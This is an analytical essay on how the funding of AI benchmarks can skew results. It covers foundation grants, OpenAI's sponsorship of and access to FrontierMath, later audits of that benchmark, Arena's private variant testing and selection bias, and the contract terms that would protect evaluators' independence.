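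Charitable funders can act faster than most governments and usually have no model of their own being tested. In its 2025 call for evaluation projects, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million and aimed to answer first applications within two or three weeks. Applicants who passed then wrote a full proposal and waited up to three more weeks to hear whether staff would investigate the grant, with any money coming later. That is still fast enough to be useful when a benchmark may last less than a year.

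The drawback of foundation funding is that a few people with money decide what everybody measures. Open Philanthropy asked for tests of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as automated AI research and cyberattacks. Aspen Digital's *Intelligence in the Public Interest* describes a plan to ask food-security experts about the biggest problems in their field and turn the answers into benchmarks. Both could be worthwhile, but voters and AI users have no say in which gets more money. Having several foundations with different interests reduces this problem. Publishing their criteria, as Open Philanthropy did at length, also helps because outsiders can then point out what is missing.

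The people who use the scores simply want them to be right, since a hospital that buys the wrong model, for example, loses money. Many companies already pay for testing, but they do it wastefully. Esposito and Zhang describe firms that each evaluate models in private and don't share what they learn. If 100 companies each spent $50,000 on similar tests (again, invented figures), the $5 million total would pay for the $2 million benchmark twice over.

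An evaluator that charges users, though, has to withhold something from those who don't pay. A journalist or a small charity may see no results at all. Truong and colleagues also warn that evaluators who sell access or consulting may subtly shape a benchmark to favour their clients. An evaluator can publish the main scores for free and charge for the details, which preserves much of the public benefit. This works only if enough customers want the details, and they may want details about office software rather than cyberattacks.

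### Whether charities should pay to measure capabilities

Some critics object to any charitable money for capability benchmarks because they think these tests speed up AI. *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Charlie_Guthmann, 2026) opened an online debate about whether benchmarks do more good than harm on average. In reply, Nick Laing suggested that benchmarks give developers a target to compete over, a better way to measure progress, and a way to attract investors. ARC Prize presents a similar effect as an advantage, writing that benchmarks "accelerate progress toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

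There is at least some public evidence of the effect on investors. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia published an article that used METR's time-horizon chart to argue for betting on AI agents. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who made a task for METR and is now "less proud" of such work, cites this article and concludes that the chart has probably increased funding for AI. Sequoia's article shows that investors find the chart useful, but they might have invested just as much without it.

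A METR researcher, speaking personally, answered this worry by saying that companies were already aiming for AI that improves itself, while the public didn't yet believe in it. If the chart mainly drove investment, the researcher would expect developers to ask METR how to build better agents and to plan around time-horizon targets. A reply in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* similarly suggests that developers have their own internal benchmarks, so public ones mostly inform everyone else. But OpenAI probably wouldn't have paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, if its internal tests had met all its needs.

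In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued that sharing this information significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even if it also raises investment. At the time, he ran the organisation that METR belonged to.

Before launching Open Philanthropy's first requests for proposals (RFPs) on measuring what AI systems can do, Cotra asked 47 experienced people working on AI risk what they thought of the planned grants (*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, 2023). The survey email said that the grants would probably bring superhuman AI closer but do more good than harm. Of the 30 people who replied, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, 4 had no idea and 1 leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been positive or leaning positive.

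But Cotra chose the 47 respondents, told them the funder's opinion first, and asked them to ignore other uses of the money. The survey is therefore decent evidence that informed people didn't think the grants were harmful, but it does little to show that the grants were the best use of charitable money. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most positive respondents, still saw about a 50% chance that Cotra could be doing something better. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but would have objected to a grant that paid for a $5 million training run. Nate Soares had no idea whether the grants were good, partly because tests might create a false sense of security and nobody had a workable plan for what to do after a warning.

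Soares's last point is hard to answer, because a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Michael Dickens argued in the 2026 debate that people with real power ignore such findings, and that developers had released models that might have crossed danger thresholds. But Open Philanthropy reports that British and American government institutes used benchmarks from its first call to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Officials evidently wanted the tests, though this doesn't show that a result changed anyone's decision.

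The objection is strongest against a public leaderboard of general ability, which gives developers a target and which they have good reason to fund themselves. It is much weaker against a private test of a specific danger, especially if an official or developer has said in advance what they would do at a given score. A charity can ask for that commitment before it pays. Tests of AI research skill are a harder case because Open Philanthropy lists this ability among the dangers it most wants to measure, while developers want to improve it for commercial reasons.

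### How a payer can influence an honest result

A payer can change what readers conclude from a benchmark without falsifying any scores, by influencing which subjects it covers and how much each one counts. Suppose model A scores 90% on coding and 60% on writing, while model B scores 70% and 85%. If the two subjects count equally, B wins by 77.5% to 75%. If coding counts for 60%, A wins by 78% to 76%. Both weightings are defensible, so a payer who prefers A only has to argue for the second. Leaving a subject out can have the same effect, and Esposito and Zhang think this may matter more in practice.

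A benchmark's difficulty can also favour one side. On easy tasks, a leading model and a much weaker rival may both score 97%, which benefits the rival. On very hard tasks, both may score close to zero, which benefits anyone who wants to show that a model isn't dangerous. If the payer can see the test items, its engineers can prepare for them even without training the model on the answers.

A developer that pays for benchmarks can time a good result to coincide with a product launch, or hold back a bad one until a newer model is out. If it can also choose which results are published, it can usually report a win even when its model is no better than a competitor's. Suppose two models are equally good and each of five independent benchmarks is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that at least one benchmark favours the developer's model is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

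Disclosing who paid doesn't prevent any of this, but readers then know to look for it. Cotra, for example, disclosed being married to Christiano and said that METR, then called ARC Evals, couldn't apply for the benchmark grants.

Anyone comparing payers can put the same questions to each of them:

| Decision | Question to ask | Arrangement to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Who chooses the subjects and their weights? | The evaluator, with reasons on record before testing |
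| How hard it is | Who sets the difficulty, and which models did they try the items on? | The evaluator, using models from several developers |
| Who sees the items | Can the payer read the questions or answers? | No, or only with a holdout set large enough to check its score |
| When results appear | Can the payer delay a result or retire the benchmark? | Dates and retirement rules fixed in the contract |
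| Which results appear | Can the payer stop publication? | The evaluator publishes every completed test |
| Whether the funding is disclosed | Where can readers find the payer, the amount and the terms? | Next to the scores |

The risks depend on who pays. If a developer funds the benchmark, its access to the test items and control over publication need the closest scrutiny, because its own models are being tested. A government may classify a result or prefer subjects that suit its national companies. A foundation's influence is greatest over the choice of subject, and it can keep that influence through grant renewals. Paying customers are likely to ask for results before the public gets them.

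A single bad answer can cancel the good ones, so adding up the good answers would be a mistake. For example, if the payer can stop publication, it makes little difference who wrote the benchmark's questions.

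## FrontierMath and other benchmarks paid for by AI developers

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students. Tier 4, added later, consists of research-level mathematics. A model answers by submitting a short program that returns the solution, so software can grade the answer. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, owns the original 300 problems, and had many of the solutions when it used FrontierMath to present its o3 model. This became public when Epoch AI published the main terms of the deal after a contributor complained.

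### How the sponsor's name came out

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former head of GitHub, first paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. The mathematicians who wrote them signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. According to a later complaint that The Decoder reported, most of the writers believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

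Epoch AI did not name a sponsor in the paper that introduced FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it had asked OpenAI for permission to name it as the funder before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of its own announcement of o3 on 20 December 2024. Readers therefore learned of the funding around the time OpenAI announced that o3 had set a record on the benchmark, with a score of just over 25%. Fortune (2025) noted that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%.

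Epoch AI thanked OpenAI in a new version of the FrontierMath paper but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the solutions. In January 2025 a contributor complained online that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organisation had made a mistake, and Epoch AI then published a clarification.

### What OpenAI got for its money

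OpenAI owned all 300 problems. It had access to the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else, and permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

Epoch AI's right to publish results protected readers, because OpenAI couldn't stop it from releasing a low score for an OpenAI model. OpenAI's exclusive access to the problems hurt readers, because Anthropic and Google could have their models tested but couldn't study the problems, practise on them or look for mistakes in the answer key.

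Epoch AI was still finishing the holdout set in January 2025. When OpenAI announced its 25% score, nobody outside the company could yet check it against problems with hidden solutions. Besiroglu's first reply had described the holdout as "unseen" by OpenAI and said it already allowed independent checks, but the clarification corrected both points.

Epoch AI later withheld more from OpenAI. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in 2026 OpenAI had access to the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions for the other 20 Tier 4 problems. This is a stronger safeguard, although OpenAI's servers still receive the problems whenever its models are tested on them.

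### Two accounts of what the contract forbade

In the first reply, Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access to the data. He added that Epoch AI had told some mathematicians, but not all, that an AI lab was paying, and that it hadn't named the lab. In the later clarification, Epoch AI said the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

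Both statements can be true if the contract required secrecy only about OpenAI's name. In that case, the contract explains why contributors weren't told the name, but Epoch AI alone was responsible for many of them not knowing that any AI company was paying. Someone who read only the first reply would have blamed the contract for both.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on data access. According to the first, the contractual ban on disclosure covered it. The second concedes that Epoch AI didn't explain the access in December, when it already had permission to name OpenAI. It leaves open whether that permission also covered the access terms, which only the contract could settle.

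Removing the secrecy clause would have let Epoch AI name OpenAI, but it wouldn't have required anyone to tell the contributors. A similar contract would need to require that someone inform them before they start. A mathematician who didn't want to help a developer improve its models lost the chance to refuse, whether or not OpenAI ever trained on the problems.

### Why o3 scored 25% in one test and 10% in another

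Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and that Epoch AI published its own test results on 18 April. The released model scored about 10%.

OpenAI had given a partial explanation at the December announcement, when its research chief, Mark Chen, said o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model could do much more work on each problem. BusinessGhana reported that the 25% probably came from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI released, and that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure.

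Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. It may have allowed more computation. It also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 right answers. If all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, the released model would have scored 16% on that set. Even if it had also solved ten problems among the 180 that Epoch AI had since made public, it would have scored only 22%.

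More computation is a likely cause. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold because models were increasingly exceeding it, so the earlier limit may have cut some attempts short.

A newer benchmark shows how much a larger budget can change the reported result. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, a score of 3%. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and across all attempts the model solved five of the 68. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the scored run. Epoch AI says that the five solutions are not a benchmark score. A developer that published them beside its rivals' single-attempt results could more than double its own result without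 reporting anything false.

Gaps like o3's aren't typical. When Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own results, most agreed closely. But GPQA consists of short science questions, where extra computation and better tools probably help less than they do on FrontierMath. Developers who report their own scores on long, hard tests should also state the model version, computation budget and problem set.

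### Did access help OpenAI's models?

Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. An OpenAI researcher said that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. Outsiders can't verify that OpenAI kept the agreement or that the researcher's statement is true. A written agreement would have increased OpenAI's legal risk if an employee later revealed a breach, but it wouldn't have made compliance easier to check.

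The 10% score is some evidence that the released o3 hadn't memorised the solutions, since a model that had would probably have scored much higher. It is weaker evidence about the December version, which may have been a different model.

Better evidence comes from comparing scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with scores on the held-out problems. Epoch AI did this for three later OpenAI models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and its report on GPT-5.4.

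| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved in the held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI hadn't received. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's results that there was no evidence of overfitting. That is correct, but the comparison can't rule out overfitting. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Access to the solutions shouldn't make a model worse, so the held-out problems are probably easier, and that difference in difficulty could hide an advantage from access.

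ARC Prize avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of its public and hidden sets. An evaluator with unmatched sets can instead test models from developers that had no access to the problems. If Anthropic's models also score 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the gap reflects difficulty. If Anthropic's gap is larger than OpenAI's, access may have helped OpenAI.

In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 53 held-out problems. Epoch AI found that this difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. With so few held-out problems, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant. Splitting the 290 problems evenly would have lowered that threshold only to about 11 or 12 points. A holdout set of this size is large enough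 to detect memorisation of the answer key but too small to detect a modest advantage.

A developer can also benefit from access to a benchmark without training on it, by running it on every version of a model and releasing the one that scores best. If 20 versions are equally good and each scores around 25% on 180 problems, chance could put the best score up to about six percentage points above the average. The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered training but not this kind of selection.

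OpenAI secretly sponsored FrontierMath and had many of the solutions when it announced a record score. This doesn't prove that it trained on the problems, and the later results give little reason to think that its scores came mainly from memorised solutions.

### The 2026 audit and version 2

Mathematical errors in the benchmark turned out to be a bigger problem for the scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about 7% of the problems were faulty, or 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the original set and released version 2 on 12 June, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

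| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

These errors had capped the scores for up to 19 months. Only 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 needed no change. If models could earn no points on the others, the highest possible score was about 57%, close to GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%. The actual maximum was probably higher, because a model could sometimes give the expected answer to a badly worded problem. Even so, a score of 50% did not mean that half of the mathematics was still out of reach.

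According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all models scored higher on version 2, but their rankings stayed similar. Version 1 was therefore adequate for comparing models, but not for judging how much mathematics they could do. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and read most of its solutions, but The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported a lower score for its GPT-5.5, about 75% on Tier 4.

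OpenAI regained the lead on Tier 4 in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorised solutions can't account for that result. A model that misses one problem in a single run can score 98% only if the set has at least 40 problems, and OpenAI had received only 28 of the private problems. If version 2 kept the earlier division of problems, GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least a dozen that Epoch AI had withheld.

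It also means that Tier 4 was used up after 14 months. When Epoch AI introduced the problems in July 2025, it warned that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

The client list on Epoch AI's *Funders* page includes a 2026 engagement with OpenAI called "FrontierMath Data Audit". The name and date suggest that OpenAI paid for at least part of the review behind version 2. Epoch AI gives no amount or description, so it is unclear whether OpenAI paid for the whole review, a separate check of its own problems, or the work of correcting them. According to the May notice, OpenAI supported "this project", which could mean the review or FrontierMath as a whole.

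The scope matters because a developer that pays for a benchmark can influence its scores through corrections. If it has the answer key, it can report the mistakes that lower its models' scores and leave out those that raise them. Its rivals can't do the same if they have never seen the problems. The similar rankings and Anthropic's lead in June are evidence against a large bias in version 2, though they aren't enough to detect a small one.

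Corrections to a benchmark can unintentionally favour one developer. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It regraded past answers to one problem and, for the other, reran every model that had scored over 10%. The changes raised the scores of five model configurations, all from OpenAI. Epoch AI treated the other developers' models fairly, but an evaluator that finds errors by reading one model's answers, instead of reviewing every problem, is most likely to notice the errors that hurt that model.

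Epoch AI now promises to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Its client list is an improvement, since readers can at least see that OpenAI paid for an audit. But Epoch AI may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, and a short title doesn't show what a client was allowed to see or change. Adding a sentence on scope and access for each benchmark contract would fix the second problem.

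### Other ways developers pay

Developers also pay Epoch AI to test their models, on terms that protect the results better. In July 2025, xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied compute credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and committed to publishing every result. It published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4, which is better evidence of its independence than a policy statement. Connection errors affected 8 of the model's 48 attempts, and Epoch AI generally counted such attempts as wrong, but the score would have been only 19% even if all eight had been right.

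Google's AI co-mathematician is a system in which AI agents help mathematicians with research. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that, under Google's terms, Epoch AI's staff typed in the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, without letting the developers see the problems or watch the system work, so the company had no chance to prepare for the questions. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Google put no limit on computation, so the score isn't directly comparable with scores from Epoch AI's standard setup.

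A developer can more easily pay for a test without controlling it when the items already exist than when it is funding a new benchmark. OpenAI has since bought access to the answer-checking programs for FrontierMath: Open Problems, even though it does not own the items. Epoch AI is the sole owner and, according to its *About FrontierMath*, offers the same access to any buyer.

Developers can also fund benchmarks through grants. In 2024 Anthropic invited outside organisations to propose evaluations for it to fund. This arrangement can let the evaluator design the test and keep the items, but the developer still decides which proposals to fund and can pass over subjects on which its models do badly. Epoch AI also lists a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024, which may have been unrelated to the call for proposals.

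Developers keep the most control when they build benchmarks themselves, and they can have good technical reasons to do so. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built an internal version from flaws of the previous three months. A company with its own security staff and computing power can replace test items that quickly, while an outside evaluator might first need to find a funder.

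As with Google's Humanity's First Exam, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of the test. Such a benchmark is useful for OpenAI's safety decisions, where a misleading score would hurt the company too. It is poor evidence for comparing OpenAI with its rivals until an outsider has checked the items and run other developers' models on them.

### Terms to put in the contract

FrontierMath's contract and the later deals suggest six terms for a benchmark that a developer pays for.

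| Term | What to agree | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The evaluator owns the items and licenses an agreed part to the developer | The payer decides who else may see or check the benchmark |
| Access | The developer may use its part only for purposes named in writing, and rivals can get the same part on the same terms | One company trains on the items, or picks its best version with them, while its rivals can't |
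| Holdout set | The evaluator finishes it before anyone announces a score, matches its difficulty to the rest and withholds both questions and answers | Nobody can check a record score, or a gap between the sets has two explanations |
| Right to publish | The evaluator may test any model and publish every result without approval | The payer suppresses a low score and the public hears only its own higher one |
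| Disclosure to contributors | Before they start, contributors learn who is paying, who will own the items and who can see them, and the public learns the same at launch | Experts unknowingly work for a company they would have refused, and readers mistake a sponsored test for an independent one |
| Correction of errors | The budget covers a review of every item, and the evaluator applies each correction to all models and publishes the changes | Wrong answers cap the scores, or repairs favour the model whose answers exposed them |

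The public learned of o3's 10% score on FrontierMath because OpenAI's contract already included the right to publish. The contract also provided for a holdout set, but too late for the announcement where one was most needed.

An evaluator that can't get all six should consider which ones it could enforce alone. It can keep a holdout set secret because it has the files, and it can publish a score without anyone's help, but it can't see what a developer does with items it has handed over. It is therefore usually better to give up some income and keep more of the items than to accept a promise not to train on them.

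The correction budget is the easiest term to forget, because the errors are still unknown when the parties sign. If careful review costs $600 a problem, as in the earlier estimate for programming tasks, reviewing FrontierMath's 350 problems would cost $210,000, though research mathematics could easily cost more. The contract should set that money aside from the start, so that the evaluator doesn't have to ask the developer for more after publishing a score the developer dislikes. It should also let the evaluator choose the reviewers.

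## Evaluators paid by investors, customers and data suppliers

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath under one contract, whose main terms eventually became public. A company whose business is testing models may have dozens of customers, including developers it ranks, and investors who expect its sales to grow. Arena publishes a free ranking and sells testing services to developers that appear in it. Vals AI keeps its test items private and sells access to similar ones. Scale AI publishes benchmarks that also serve as advertising for the training data and experts it supplies.

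### How Arena makes money

Arena, formerly LMArena, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. These comparisons, known as battles, give each model a rating. The chance that model A beats model B depends on the gap between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

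P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their battles, and one with a 15-point lead should win 52%.

Anyone can read Arena's ranking for free, but in September 2025 the company began selling developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) puts its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more models, as the research firm Sacra points out. Roof and Drew, in The Information, name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers.

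Investors have put $450 million into the company in three rounds:

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $0.6 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), UC Investments |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures |

LMArena announced the January round itself, and Reuters reported that the round tripled the company's valuation in about eight months. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the October figures. The $3.1 billion valuation is roughly 31 times annualised revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect sales to keep growing fast.

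This gives Arena a reason to make testing attractive to developers. A developer will test more unreleased models if it can keep bad results private, so requiring Arena to publish every result would probably reduce its sales. But developers also want a ranking that the public trusts, because they quote it when they launch models. Arena could lose readers and customers if people thought developers could buy a good position.

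### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. It combines several data sources covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To trace anonymous models, the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their own identity.

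"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private model variants from Meta on Arena's main ranking in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's separate vision ranking, Meta had 43. The paper found none from academic laboratories. Arena didn't require developers to publish every variant's score, so a developer could test many and release the one that did best.

Users also saw some developers' models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles in a day, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%. Eighty-three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, shared 29.7%.

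A developer that serves its own model can record every prompt Arena sends it, so the more often the model appears, the more training data the developer can collect. Testing more variants has the same effect. When the researchers ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To estimate what such data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different amounts of it. When they raised Arena's share of the training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is the paper's widely quoted 112% gain. The same data did little to improve results on the other tasks they tried, which suggests that the model had mostly learned what scores well on this kind of test.

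Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm. Cohere develops models that Arena ranks, and the team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. Cohere therefore stood to gain from showing that Arena favoured larger rivals. The paper discloses this, and its other authors came from universities and a non-profit institute. Arena confirmed several of the underlying facts in its reply, so the connection to Cohere matters less for those.

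### Why the best of many variants scores too high

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model. Votes are noisy, so each variant's rating differs from its true value by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The developer publishes the highest rating.

The chance that all ten errors fall below x is Φ(x/10)^10, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This equals one half when Φ(x/10) is about 0.933, at x = 15. So the winner's rating is at least 15 points too high half the time, and 15.4 points too high on average, even though nobody has falsified a vote or improved a model.

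| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a limit of 20 per developer would do little good. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of three, which would keep the excess to about 8.5 points.

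The excess also shrinks as votes accumulate. Between evenly matched models, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. If there are no ties, the standard error after n votes is therefore roughly 347/√n points, which is 11 after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. A standard deviation of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes.

If the winning variant then receives 2,000 new votes and Arena counts them together with the old ones, the 15-point excess falls to about 6 points. If Arena drops the old votes, the excess disappears. But a developer gets most of its publicity on launch day, before the new votes come in.

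Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That larger gap probably reflects some real difference in how much users liked the two versions, and a developer that releases the better one is doing what customers would want.

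The paper's simulation is weaker evidence because its result depends almost entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants' ratings differ. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. If the ratings are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

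### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepts some recommendations and disputes most of the main findings.

| Finding | Arena's reply | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Open models receive much less data | Their share is 40.9%, and the paper left out models such as Llama | The two nearly agree, because the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6% |
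| Testing many variants can add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread, and the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | Arena is right that 100 points is unsupported |
| Identical models received different scores | The gap is within the margin of error | True, but a developer that picks the higher score still benefits from the error |
| Large developers get preferential testing | Any developer can submit as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere tested nine in early 2025 | Developers made unequal use of private testing, but the paper doesn't prove that Arena refused anyone |
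| Arena had an unstated policy on private tests | It published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 | Both have a point, since Arena promised in the same reply to state explicitly that developers may test several variants |
| Training on Arena data brings a 112% gain | ArenaHard has 500 prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes | The experiment shows a gain on Arena-style prompts, not on the live ranking |
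| Some developers' models appear more often | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users | Arena confirms the unequal sampling and gives a reason for it |

The estimate of 11 points looks realistic. With a standard error of 6 points after 3,000 votes, the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high, and ties would reduce that slightly. Even 11 points could move a model several places where scores are close together.

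Cohere's nine private tests don't settle whether developers had equal access. According to the paper, Cohere ran none before 2025 and learned about the practice only when it asked Arena about its own model in late 2024. Even if every developer is allowed to test privately, the practice favours companies that know about it and have many variants to enter.

### What Arena changed, and what it didn't

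In April 2025, Arena said that the Llama 4 model on its ranking was a version Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Readers who downloaded the ordinary model would not have received the version that earned the score. Arena added the downloadable version to the ranking and promised to change its rules.

In May 2025, after the dispute with Singh and colleagues, LMArena (2025) published a new policy. LMArena would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In the example above, a developer with exactly ten equally good variants would have avoided the label, even though its score would have been 15 points too high on average. The policy also promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted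 205 models that Arena had almost entirely removed from battles, compared with 47 on its official list.

The April 2026 version, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is stricter in one respect, because it treats any score that includes votes from before a model's release as preliminary, however few variants the developer tested. But it no longer specifies how many fresh votes are enough, and it sets the minimum for listing a model at 1,000 votes, whereas the 2025 version generally aimed for 3,000.

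Developers can still test several variants in secret and withdraw them. Arena hasn't adopted the recommendations to publish every score and set a fixed limit on private variants, the two that would do most to stop developers from selecting their best results. Its 2026 policy guarantees only that 20% of battles will be between public models, so unreleased models could take part in up to 80%. Unpaid voters may therefore spend much of their time on tests whose results they will never see.

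In 2025 Arena said it would release all the votes behind its public ranking so that anyone could reproduce it, but its 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction" of the data. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, another version of the policy, has the same wording and the same rules on private variants. Arena says it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the ratings. Reweighting may well prevent that bias, but it doesn't change how much training material each developer collects.

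Arena does log changes to its methods. In October 2026, it noted in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that a new definition of command-line reliability had shifted many models' scores. Readers at least needn't mistake that shift for progress.

None of this shows that a developer can pay for a better rating. The private tests that Singh and colleagues traced took place from January to March 2025, before Arena became a company and at least five months before it sold its first evaluation. The documented practice of selective publication could distort scores, but sales didn't cause it. Singh and colleagues suggest that the practice grew out of a series of concessions to large developers, whose cooperation a ranking depends on even when it charges nothing.

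The later sales create a conflict of interest, but nobody has publicly measured its effect. A researcher could look for an effect by comparing how the ratings of customers' and non-customers' models changed after September 2025 with how the same models did on independent tests. This would require a full customer list and the number of private tests each developer ran. The question became more pressing in October 2026, when Arena released an Alignment Index meant to measure how AI can deviate from human values. Developers may care even more about that score than about a popularity ranking.

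### Vals AI and the sale of similar questions

Vals AI tests models on professional work such as law, finance and software engineering. Its co-founder reports in Krishnan (2026), *Series A*, that it raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation in August 2026. The lead investor, a16z, also co-led Arena's first round and called Arena's evaluations the "de facto standard" in its account of that investment. Krishnan writes that Vals AI's revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, but gives no dollar amount.

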